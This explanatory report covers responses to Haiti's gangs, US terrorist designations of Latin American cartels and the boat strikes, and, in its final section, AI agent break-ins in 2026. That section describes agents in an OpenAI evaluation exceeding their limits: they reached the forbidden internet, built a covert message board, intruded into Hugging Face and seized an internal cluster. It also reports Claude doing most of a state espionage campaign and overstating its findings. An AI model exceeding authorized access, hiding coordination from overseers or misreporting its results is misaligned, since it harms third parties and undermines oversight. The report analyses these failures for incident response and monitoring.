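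The most publicized operation shows why the claims need checking. On 2 December Salvadoran soldiers landed by boat in Carrefour, a large suburb that gangs had held for more than two years. Bukele announced that they had neutralized all threats, and Africanews' *Salvadoran forces in Haiti secure critical infrastructure from gangs* (2026) reported that they had retaken a power facility and the coastguard headquarters. The Haitian police confirmed only that they had taken Salvadoran soldiers to the coastguard base, where the Haitian coastguard was coordinating the deployment. An Al Jazeera report, republished by Dominican Republic Post as *Salvadoran troops in Haiti seize critical infrastructure from gangs* (2026), said that the base was the last place in Carrefour still under state control. The soldiers can hardly have retaken it, then, though they may have prevented its capture.

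Other results from the autumn also rest on the word of the forces involved:

- The Haitian police said that they killed at least 54 suspected gang members in Martissant, at the capital's southern entrance, on 19 and 20 November without losing an officer. They did not say what ground they had retaken.
- The Gang Suppression Force said that it killed at least six suspects on a bridge between Tabarre and Croix-des-Bouquets, and reported seizing weapons in Cité Soleil and Gros-Morne.
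- Bukele said that his helicopters had bombed a gang leader's house and that most of the gang had run away.

*Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026), an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom, reports finding no independent count of the dead in Martissant. The UN's published figures stop at the end of September, before the Salvadorans arrived. The offensive had produced no lasting territorial gains by early December. The only confirmed Salvadoran deaths in the offensive were three soldiers killed on 20 November while handling explosives at their base.

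### Three views of Viv Ansanm

In a Small Wars Journal note, Sullivan and his colleagues call Haiti a "full blown criminal insurgency" and an example of the point at which the state implodes. They put the country close to collapse, the last of Sullivan's four levels, and describe the gangs as political as well as criminal.

The International Crisis Group, which interviewed more than 300 people over almost four years, including former gang members, is more sceptical of Viv Ansanm's political claims. The gang coalition's leaders say they protect poor Haitians from greedy elites and colonial powers, but they kept robbing the poor. Some announced a political party but never took the steps to register it. Crisis Group concludes that the leaders want allies in the next government and, ultimately, a general amnesty.

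The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC) rejects the insurgent label, describing the gangs as "neither insurgents nor revolutionaries". It sees their leaders as brokers who decide which goods, votes and aid convoys pass between the state and the neighbourhoods they control. On this view, the leaders do not want to replace the state, because they make their living as intermediaries between it and the people. A strategy that treats the gangs as an outside enemy will miss the politicians and business owners who pay and protect them.

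Part of this is the old argument over what counts as an insurgent. Under Sullivan's definition, a group is a criminal insurgent if it attacks the state to gain control of its own territory and freedom from prosecution. GI-TOC agrees that the gangs want both, but does not use the label because it assumes that an insurgent stands outside the system and wants to take it over.

The disagreement about how far the gangs depend on their sponsors is more useful, because it can be tested against evidence. If GI-TOC is right, prosecuting the sponsors and cutting off their money should weaken the gangs badly. If the International Crisis Group is right that the gangs came to dominate their former patrons after 2021, those measures would come too late to have as much effect. The siege of 2024 supports the International Crisis Group's view, since no politician is known to have directed it and it brought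 down a sitting prime minister. Extortion, piracy and drug trafficking also give the gangs income that a sponsor cannot withdraw. But there is some support for GI-TOC's view from the third quarter of 2026. Gangs murdered residents who had spoken out against gang leaders' attempts to interfere in the coming elections, and gangs that no longer depended on politicians would have less reason to care who won.

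The gangs' resilience supports GI-TOC's other main point, that killing leaders does not break the system. In July 2025, police killed the leader of Kokorat San Ras, a gang in Artibonite. The gang quickly found a new leader, and in some areas it attacked more often than before.

All three think force alone will fail. Small Wars Journal recommends diplomacy and political talks alongside policing. The International Crisis Group wants the state to gain the upper hand first and then negotiate, with lighter sentences for those who disarm but no blanket impunity. GI-TOC puts more weight on financial investigations and trials of the gangs' sponsors. The United States listed Viv Ansanm as a terrorist organization in May 2025. None of these plans required the listing, and it makes negotiation legally riskier.

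### Too little recognition or too few troops?

Officials had evidence of the threat by November 2022 at the latest. By then, a gang leader had twice publicly cut off the capital's fuel to force out a prime minister. If Resolution 2793 was the first response that matched the threat, officials took about three years from the second blockade, and four from the first, to recognise it. If a matching response requires troops on the ground, that response had still not arrived in December 2026.

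It is harder to show that the police label caused the delay. Henry asked for an armed force, and the Security Council had already described Chérizier as a threat to the country's peace and stability. Haiti got a mission labelled as police because Kenya offered police, after countries with stronger armies had declined to lead. The Kenyan court's ruling is the clearest case so far in which the label did matter. If Kenya had been sending soldiers, the judge's objection would not have applied, and Henry would not have needed to be in Nairobi when the gangs closed the airport. The label accounts for months of a delay that lasted years.

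Money and troop numbers explain the missions' results better than the labels do. The Kenyan-led mission had less than half of the 2,500 people it was promised, and even 2,500 would have been a small force for a capital region of about three million. The peacekeepers of 2007 had nearly three times as many soldiers as the Kenyan-led mission was promised, and they faced gangs that held only a few districts.

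One serious objection to this explanation is that the money depended partly on the kind of mission. Compulsory dues fund a UN peacekeeping operation, whereas a police-support mission run by volunteer countries has to ask for donations. The United States tried to convert the mission into a peacekeeping operation in late 2024, and Russia and China blocked it. But they were objecting to another UN intervention in Haiti, and did not claim that the gangs were merely criminals.

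Resolution 2793 is the closest test of whether earlier recognition would have changed the response. It gave the force a tougher mandate, a reliable supply system and room for 5,500 people, but fourteen months later three-fifths of those places were still unfilled. Bukele, by contrast, sent about 2,500 soldiers within weeks. He did so after losing four of his own men, in the months before an election, and without waiting for anyone to reclassify the gangs.

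## The United States labels cartels and gangs terrorists, 2011 to 2026

By 13 November 2026, the United States had listed 22 Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups as Foreign Terrorist Organizations, including Haiti's Viv Ansanm. The list had included no Mexican cartel or Central American gang before February 2025, although members of Congress had been asking for such listings since 2011. American officials rejected the idea twice, though not because they thought the cartels were harmless.

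### Two refusals

On 30 March 2011 Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill ordering the secretary of state to list the Zetas, La Familia Microacana, the Sinaloa Cartel and several others. Anyone who helped a listed cartel would have faced up to 15 extra years in prison, or life if someone died as a result. He argued in the Texas Tribune's *Lawmaker Seeks to Label Cartels Terrorists* (2011) that federal law defines terrorism as intimidating civilians or a government by assassination or kidnapping, and that the cartels "fall squarely into that definition".

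Henry Cuellar, a Democrat from Laredo, thought the bill would hurt Calderón and add nothing, because the Kingpin Act of 1999 already froze traffickers' assets. McCaul replied, incorrectly, that the act reached only a cartel's leaders. Washington had used it in April 2009 to sanction the Sinaloa Cartel and the Zetas as whole organizations, and it also covers people who materially assist them.

The Obama administration sided with Cuellar. "We already have very, very strong penalties," a Justice Department official said that May, according to Justice in Mexico (2011). McCaul's bill died in committee.

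President Donald Trump revived the idea in November 2019, after cartel gunmen killed nine US-Mexican citizens in the state of Sonora. On 6 December he wrote that the necessary work was complete but that he would hold off because López Obrador had asked him to, DW reported. Officials in 2011 had thought the label redundant, while Trump in 2019 wanted it but valued Mexico's cooperation more, so neither refusal fits the theory that officials failed to see the threat.

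### How a listing works

To list a group as a foreign terrorist organization (FTO), the secretary of state must find that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or terrorist activity (or has the ability and intent to), and that this threatens Americans or US national security. The statute's definition of national security includes economic interests.

Immigration law defines "terrorist activity" without requiring a political motive. The definition excludes the use of guns and explosives "for mere personal monetary gain", but cartels can still meet it through assassination or taking hostages to coerce a government, because the exclusion does not apply to those acts. The State Department's annual terrorism report requires a political motive, so the department could omit the 2010 Juárez car bomb from the report and later list the Juárez Cartel as a terrorist organization without any change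 in the law.

A listing takes effect when the Federal Register, the government's official journal, publishes it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the State Department's *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation of Los Choneros and Los Lobos* (2025), which lists two Ecuadorian gangs, a month before the Register published it. A listed group can challenge its listing in court, and the secretary must review each listing at least every five years. Congress can also cancel a listing by passing a law, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* explains.

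The other listing, Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT), is based on an executive order from September 2001. It is mainly a financial sanction, and Congress has no special procedure for reversing it. The table compares both listings with the older tools.

| Tool | Main effect | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Kingpin Act | Freezes assets, bars traffickers from entry | People who deal with or materially assist a listed trafficker; up to 30 years in prison for company officers |
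| Racketeering law | Prison for taking part in a criminal enterprise | People whom prosecutors can tie to a pattern of crimes |
| SDGT | Freezes assets | Also foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions |
| FTO | Makes material support a crime, bars entry and often asylum | Anyone under US jurisdiction who knowingly gives the group almost any goods or services; up to life in prison if someone dies |

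The terrorist label adds the crime of material support. Prosecutors in a racketeering case must tie the defendant to the enterprise's crimes, but in a material-support case they need only show that he knowingly provided money, lodging, transport or some other service to a group he knew was listed or engaged in terrorism. A warehouse owner who has never handled drugs can be guilty if he knowingly rents space to such a group.

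The financial sanctions added less. All of the first eight groups except Cárteles Unidos, an alliance from Michoacán, were already under US sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Designating Cartels and Other Criminal Organizations as Foreign Terrorists* (2025). American University (2025) summarized the views of experts who considered the label redundant for that reason, but acknowledged that the older sanctions have no equivalent material-support clause.

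### From eight groups to 22

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an order calling for the "total elimination" of these groups' presence in the United States. The first listings took effect a month later.

| Date | Groups added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2025 | Mexico: Sinaloa, Jalisco, Northeast (formerly the Zetas) and Gulf cartels, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, Cárteles Unidos. Elsewhere: MS-13, Tren de Aragua (Venezuela) | 8 |
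| May 2025 | Viv Ansanm and Gran Grif (Haiti) | 10 |
| September 2025 | Los Choneros and Los Lobos (Ecuador), Barrio 18 | 13 |
| November–December 2025 | Cartel de los Soles (Venezuela), Clan del Golfo (Colombia) | 15 |
| June 2026 | Primeiro Comando da Capital and Comando Vermelho (Brazil) | 17 |
| July 2026 | Chone Killers (Ecuador), Juárez Cartel and Los Viagras (Mexico) | 20 |
| September 2026 | Los Tiguerones (Ecuador) | 21 |
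| 13 November 2026 | Los Lorenzana (Guatemala) | 22 |

Mexico has eight groups on the list, more than any other country. The United States added the Juárez Cartel sixteen years after the cartel's car bomb.

The policy has not been consistent. Verza pointed out in *U.S. Designates 22 Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups* that Trump pardoned Juan Orlando Hernández, a former Honduran president who was serving 45 years for drug trafficking and whom witnesses had accused of protecting the Sinaloa Cartel.

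### The separate claim of armed conflict

An FTO listing does not authorize military force. In July 2026, Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, declared that Mexican cartels had the same legal status as ISIS or al-Qaeda, according to Blanco (2026), in *Gobierno de Trump compara a carteles mexicanos con ISIS y Al Qaeda*. That is true of the terrorist list but not of the authority to use force, because the United States fought al-Qaeda under an authorization that Congress passed in 2001, and Congress has passed nothing similar for cartels.

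To justify using force, the administration relies on a different argument. It told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels that began with its first strike on a boat, on 2 September 2025. Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* reported that the administration called the dead "unlawful combatants" and claimed that a classified Justice Department finding let it kill them without court involvement.

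*US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (Bertrand, 2026) described a secret list attached to that finding, which named at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers. The public list had only 13 Latin American groups in September 2025, so some of the secret targets were probably never on it. Nobody outside the government can check why they were chosen.

The two policies are still connected in practice. According to ASIS International's *US Designates Cartels as Terror Orgs*, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer now at the International Crisis Group, argued in February 2025 that terrorist listings had helped lead to military action before. He added that people close to Trump saw the cartel listings as a step towards it. The strikes began less than seven months later.

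### The boat strikes

By 30 November 2026, the US military had destroyed at least 81 vessels in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific and killed at least 249 people, by CNN's count. Other totals that week ranged from 246 to 250, partly because some survivors were never found. CNN counted 26 people who initially survived a strike, 23 of whom are presumed dead at sea.

Before September 2025 the Coast Guard stopped suspected drug boats and arrested their crews, and it has continued to do so in the eastern Pacific without killing anyone. The military says intelligence confirms that each boat it hits is carrying drugs or working for traffickers, but it has published no evidence that the boats carried drugs or that their crews had ties to a cartel.

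The first strike is the most disputed. It killed nine men and left two clinging to the wreckage, and the military killed them in a second strike. The White House said the second strike was lawful self-defence, meant to make sure the boat was destroyed. Some legal scholars replied that killing the survivors would have been illegal whether or not there was an armed conflict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026). Their argument is well founded, because the law of war protects shipwrecked fighters who have stopped fighting.

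Two lawsuits may reveal more facts. In January 2026, the families of two Trinidadian men killed in October 2025 sued for wrongful death. In November, Ecuadorian fishermen sued over a March attack, according to *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), from the aggregator Freedom Bunker. They say drones from a US vessel hit their boat hours after Ecuador's navy had searched it and found no contraband.

### Does the armed-conflict claim hold?

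The administration argues that cartels are organized and armed, that their drugs kill Americans on the scale of a war, and that the United States may defend itself. Part of this is sound. Clan del Golfo has an estimated 9,000 fighters, and the Jalisco cartel has used drones and improvised explosives against the Mexican authorities. Both would probably pass the test of organization, and their profit motive does not matter in law.

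The claim of an armed conflict fails on intensity, which concerns fighting between the parties and so does not include overdose deaths. US forces and these groups had not clashed at sea before 2 September 2025, so the first strike cannot be justified by a conflict that it supposedly began. The campaign has not become much more like a conflict since. No American service member has been hurt, and repeated attacks on boats that do not shoot back are poor evidence of hostilities between two sides.

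Organization is also a problem once the claim extends to two dozen groups, because each group must meet the tests on its own unless it coordinates closely with others. Even in a real armed conflict, the military may lawfully attack only fighters and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and it is not obvious that a boatman paid to carry cocaine is either.

Without an armed conflict, police rules apply, and killing a suspect who threatens nobody's life is unlawful. Finucane calls such killings murder, as quoted in *6 Killed in Caribbean Boat Bombing as Trump, Hegseth Continue 'Murder' Spree* from Common Dreams, an openly critical outlet. The UN special rapporteur Ben Saul counted 68 strikes and at least 223 deaths up to August 2026, and concluded that the attacks were unlawful and plausibly crimes against humanity.

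The administration's conduct also undercuts its claim. CBS News' *Alleged drug smugglers jumped overboard in latest boat strikes, U.S. military says* reported that the United States sent home two survivors the Navy had picked up in October 2025. It could have detained them as enemies if it was at war, or put them on trial if it was fighting crime.

Resolutions in Congress to stop the strikes failed while Republicans held both chambers, but Democrats will control the next Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing whether the military followed its targeting procedures, but not whether the strikes are legal.

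### The capture of Maduro

The listing of the Cartel de los Soles took effect on 24 November 2025. Washington alleged that Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, led the group. Less than six weeks later, US forces captured him in Caracas and took him to New York, where he faced drug charges that prosecutors had first announced in 2020.

The Cartel de los Soles is an odd thing to list because, as Verza notes, it is not really a cartel. Venezuelans began using the name in the 1990s for military officers who had grown rich from drug-running. It refers to the sun-shaped badges on their uniforms. There was serious evidence that Venezuelan officials trafficked drugs, but in listing the group, the United States also treated them as one organization under Maduro's command, which was an open question.

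Verza calls the listings a pretext for capturing Maduro. They did not provide a legal basis for the capture. The indictment gave prosecutors grounds to try him but did not authorize the use of force in another country. An attack on a state's territory falls under the rules for conflict between states, whatever a cartel's status.

### Prosecutions and sanctions

By August 2026 the US government had announced at least 56 cases alleging material support to a listed group, charged at least 291 people over cartel-related activity and added more than 380 Latin American people and entities to its sanctions list, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Where FTO-Designated Cartels Operate* (2026). The 56 cases include arrests and forfeitures as well as convictions, so they measure enforcement effort more than results.

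Prosecutors did not need a terrorism law for the most important case. In April 2026 prosecutors in New York charged the governor of Sinaloa and nine other current and former officials with drug and weapons offences for allegedly protecting the Sinaloa Cartel. The Barrio Azteca guilty plea of July 2026 also rested on older laws. Material-support charges may prove most useful against suppliers and money launderers whom prosecutors cannot link to a shipment, but showing this would take a study of which cases prosecutors could not have brought under the older laws.

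### Banks and businesses

Companies have good reason to worry. In June 2026 the Treasury sanctioned two Mexicans and nine entities over fuel smuggling linked to the Jalisco cartel, and warned banks about schemes that use fuel distributors, freight companies and customs paperwork. The law firm Miller & Chevalier advises clients to review their partners across the region, but it sells such reviews and so has an interest in recommending them.

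Extortion is the hardest problem with the terrorist label. Avocado growers in Michoacán pay listed groups out of fear, and a company that knowingly pays could in principle be prosecuted for supporting terrorists. Mexico objected early because so many businesses might be exposed to prosecution.

There is no good public count of the accounts banks have closed, the investments firms have cancelled or the extortion payments that have stopped because of the listings, so nobody can yet tell whether the listings have hurt the cartels more than they have hurt the cartels' victims.

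### Drugs

The evidence that the policy has reduced drug supply is very weak. Common Dreams reported in October 2026 that cheap cocaine was still reaching the United States. Most fentanyl, the drug behind many of the overdoses that Trump cites, comes overland from Mexico, so sinking boats in the Caribbean could hardly affect its supply.

A fall in overdose deaths would not prove much either, because deaths had started to drop before the first listing. A fair test would compare drug prices and purity on routes the military attacked with those on routes it left alone. Even that comparison would be difficult, because traffickers can switch routes, as they did in Dell's study of Mexican towns.

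### Asylum

The Congressional Research Service's *Designating Mexican Drug Cartels as Foreign Terrorists* (2019) noted a worry that Mexicans would seek asylum by claiming that terrorists were threatening them. A listing may make such a claim sound stronger, but it can also defeat the claim, because immigration law bars people who have given material support to a terrorist group from asylum. US immigration judges have applied the bar to people who acted under duress. A shopkeeper who fled MS-13 after years of paying it could lose her case because of the payments. How often this has happened since February 2025 is unknown.

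### Mexico's response

Mexico had warned for years that the terrorist label would damage cooperation and invite intervention. Sheinbaum answered the first listings with a constitutional amendment. Article 40 now rejects foreign intervention "under any circumstances", and article 19 requires judges to jail people accused of terrorism before trial, according to Infobae's *México se blinda ante designación de cárteles como terroristas* (2026). The lower house passed the amendment by 417 votes to 36.

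Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, has never accepted the terrorist label. "We call it organized crime, because that is the legal classification," she said on 10 November 2026, adding that no US listing authorized unilateral action in Mexico, according to Por Esto's *Presidenta Sheinbaum rechaza llamar terroristas a los cárteles* (2026). In June she had said that Mexico's criminal code reserves terrorism for groups that harm civilians to bring down or act against a government, El Horizonte's *Cuestiona Sheinbaum que EUA llame terroristas a grupos criminales* (2026) reported. That reading is narrow, because the code also covers violence that spreads fear to pressure the authorities, which fairly describes what the Sinaloa Cartel did in Culiacán in 2019.

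The US ambassador, Ronald Johnson, tried to reassure Mexico in October 2026. He told a Milken Institute investors' meeting that many people thought the purpose of the listings was to drop bombs on the cartels, but "that was not the reason", Infobae reported. He said the aim was to use financial sanctions and terrorism charges against whole networks. That accurately describes what a listing does in law, but his assurance offers Mexico less protection than it seems to, because the United States bases its boat strikes on the armed-conflict claim, which Johnson did not withdraw.

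Cooperation has survived, contrary to the warnings. Mexico handed over 29 cartel figures soon after the first listings. García Harfuch still meets the DEA and the FBI every three or four months to review extraditions and share intelligence. But Mexico refused a US request to take part in operations on its soil, and on 26 November Sheinbaum called a new DEA tip line for Mexicans "an act of interference", according to AFP's *Mexico bristles at US hotline for tips about drug cartels*.

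The terrorist label probably did little to secure Mexico's cooperation. Trump was also threatening tariffs, and Sheinbaum wants to extend the free-trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Mexico might have handed over the same 29 men without the label.

### Governments that followed

Canada listed seven of the eight groups in February 2025, while trying to avoid US tariffs. Guatemala declared MS-13 and Barrio 18 terrorists that October. Argentina added the Jalisco cartel in March 2026, then the Sinaloa Cartel and La Nueva Familia Michoacana in October. That same month, Costa Rica announced that it would classify six Mexican cartels as terrorist groups.

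These decisions are weak evidence that the label is right, since several of the governments wanted Washington's goodwill. But the idea was not purely American, as El Salvador's Supreme Court had called the country's gangs terrorists in 2015 and Ecuador had applied the label to 22 gangs in 2024.

### Better understanding or wider powers?

Each US listing is based on a file that may contain classified intelligence, and some of those files may be very good. The Treasury's work on fuel smuggling shows that it understands in detail how the Jalisco cartel earns money outside the drug trade. But the Treasury could have investigated the companies involved under the older sanctions.

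The public record gives less reason for confidence. The list includes a Venezuelan cartel that may not be an organization. The July 2026 notice, reproduced by Small Wars Journal, gives Barrio Azteca as another name for the Juárez Cartel, although it was a separate gang allied with the cartel. Treating the two as one group may be convenient for prosecutors, who can charge anyone who helps either, but it would mislead an analyst trying to work out who gives orders to whom. Both the test for armed conflict and Lessing's conditional repression depend on that command structure.

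So far the terrorist label has mainly given the government wider powers. The boat strikes may even have reduced what it knows. A Coast Guard crew that stops a suspected smuggling boat can prove whether it was carrying drugs, and brings back any drugs, phones and suspects, who may name their employers. Most of this evidence is lost when a missile destroys the boat.

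## How break-ins by AI agents were first recorded in 2026

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had been testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and spent a weekend inside them. Nine days passed before anyone worked out that the agents were responsible and that no human had ordered the attack, whereas officials who disagreed about cartels knew that people were giving the orders.

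An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model, that uses software tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a goal without a person approving each step. A developer can run thousands of agents at once and log what each one does, often including its written reasoning.

AI-assisted cybercrime is computer crime in which people direct AI systems to do some or most of the work. Rogue AI activity is harmful action that an AI system takes without any human directing or authorizing it. Both can leave much the same traces on a victim's servers.

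### The ordinary case, with people in charge

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its service. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

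According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

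Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That describes how the attack was carried out, but it is misleading about who was responsible, because people picked the victims, according to the same report. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results and could not have left it unsupervised for long.

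The existing categories worked well enough in this case. Anthropic could name a culprit and a motive, and over ten days it banned the accounts, warned affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. It would have done the same if Claude had done half as much of the work. The attribution to China is weaker, because Anthropic published little evidence for it.

### The test at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report on the incident that it ran the test in an isolated environment, without some of the safeguards in its public products, so that the results would reflect what the models could do. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest.

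The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some had tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. Agents left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied their software packages, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. During the incident, 93 percent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

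OpenAI let in investigators from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Early accounts had described the agents as stealing answers, and a speaker in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* compared them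 to a student who goes to the teacher's house for the answer key.

Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company. While the attack was under way, one agent described it in its logged reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". The attack therefore counts as rogue AI activity, although people at OpenAI had created the conditions for it.

### Who saw what

The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report, together with Hugging Face's own announcement.

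| 2026 | Who | What they saw | What they called it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Not stated | Not stated |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which they traced to ExploitGym | Activity from an evaluation | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
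| 5–6 July | OpenAI's responders | A crashed package server with signs of a takeover | A security incident | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to the vendor; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion over the weekend of 11–13 July | An intrusion by an AI agent system, operator unknown | Removed the intruder, told law enforcement and published an account on 16 July |
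| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement | Another company's security incident | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | An alert about unusual requests linked to the package server | Unexpected model behaviour | Began to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same credentials in both investigations | Probably a single incident | OpenAI blocked the test and told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

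Other accounts give different dates for a few of these events. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier, starts the campaign on 9 July because it includes preparations on other companies' systems (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). A timeline that the programmer Simon Willison built from OpenAI's talk at a security conference puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July.

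OpenAI made the link with Hugging Face about 55 days after the first sighting. The figure is approximate because the company dates that sighting only to "around the same time" as 26 May. The link came 23 days after the alert of 27 June and 15 days after the server crashed. Agents had left a file on the server as early as 20 April, but there is no sign that anyone noticed it then, so counting it as a warning would be unfair.

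### Security faults inside OpenAI

The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to explain, because the responders got most of the facts right. They traced the activity to a particular evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to move through the network, but they still advised that the run could continue.

The word "evaluation" may have made the alert look harmless. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a responder who saw attacks coming from it could easily conclude that the test was working. It would have been more useful to check whether the agents were attacking anything outside the test, as they were on 27 June.

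On 5 July the responders treated the takeover of the server as a fault to repair. They withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw. This was good security work, and it incidentally wiped the message board, but it didn't address the agents' tendency to look for a way around the restrictions. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

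OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not realize that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Yet one team had seen an agent using it in May, and the 27 June responders had described it. That information had not reached the people deciding whether to resume the tests. This kind of failure is common in large organizations, and it could have happened even if everyone had agreed on what to call the agents' behaviour.

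Existing incident categories probably made the agents' behaviour harder to recognize. OpenAI later wrote that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. A security team that receives a report of a compromised server will look for the flaw, but it has less reason to ask researchers who study model behaviour why hundreds of agents are leaving one another messages.

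Better monitoring might have caught the attack. OpenAI has an automatic review system for its products but had not used it in this test. When OpenAI later ran the system on transcripts from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew that those transcripts contained an attack. A harder test would be to pick them out from ordinary runs of a hacking test without raising more false alarms than staff could handle.

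Almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw, and when, comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, but their investigation did not cover how the company responded. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their own report. OpenAI's account is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* used that account to argue that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

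### What Hugging Face could tell from its logs

Hugging Face quickly recognized that an AI was carrying out the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived machines. The company used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events.

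"Autonomous" described how the attack was carried out, but Hugging Face still assumed that somebody was behind it. In its announcement, the company referred to "the attacker's agents" and suggested that they might have run on either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. In either case, a person would have chosen the model and directed it to attack Hugging Face. The company did not mention the possibility that a leading developer had lost control of a test.

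That was a sensible assumption in July 2026. People had chosen the targets in the best-known precedent, the campaign that Anthropic had reported eight months earlier. Hugging Face's logs showed what the intruder did on the company's servers, but they could not show what instructions it had received. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's account as the victim's view and notes that OpenAI later supplied the information Hugging Face did not have.

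By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigation had turned up one clue, the name of OpenAI's package server. Even a certain match would not have ruled out a dishonest employee or an outside hacker working through OpenAI's machines. Only OpenAI had the instructions and transcripts needed to show that nobody had asked for the attack.

Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models for its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers.

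Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. It also closed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, as it would have had to do whoever the intruder was. The missing information about the intruder mattered more at OpenAI, whose agents turned back to the company's own network between 13 and 19 July and gained full control of a research cluster. If Hugging Face had known on 13 July whom to call, OpenAI could have stopped the test six days earlier.

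### How the two companies found out

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity on its own network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because they had been taken in the attack it had announced four days earlier. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the affair.

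The discovery was lucky, because the two investigations could have continued separately for some time if OpenAI had found no credentials or had cancelled them without asking. Three days earlier, OpenAI had been in touch with Hugging Face about the same attack and had asked only whether its own data was safe.

In June, OpenAI's staff had not thought it necessary to stop any runs, but on 20 July the company blocked ExploitGym completely. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

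By then the agents had done far more damage, and they had done it to another company. The earlier incidents had mostly affected OpenAI's own servers, where stopping the test meant losing research time and letting it continue seemed to do little harm.

### From "security incident" to "warning shot"

OpenAI (2026) told the public about the break-in on 21 July, in a post that presented it as a "security incident during model evaluation" but also called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later the company described it as a "warning shot" for the world and as evidence that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Its technical report called it the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

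News reports often used the word "rogue". Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, objected in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that the word let the company blame the model instead of admitting that it had botched an experiment.

Calling the agents "rogue" correctly implies that nobody ordered the attack, but it can wrongly suggest that nobody was at fault. OpenAI's staff had switched off safeguards, included tasks that might have no solution, given many agents the same password, and resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over their own server. OpenAI's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

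Some American officials have focused on OpenAI rather than the model. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into the incident, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

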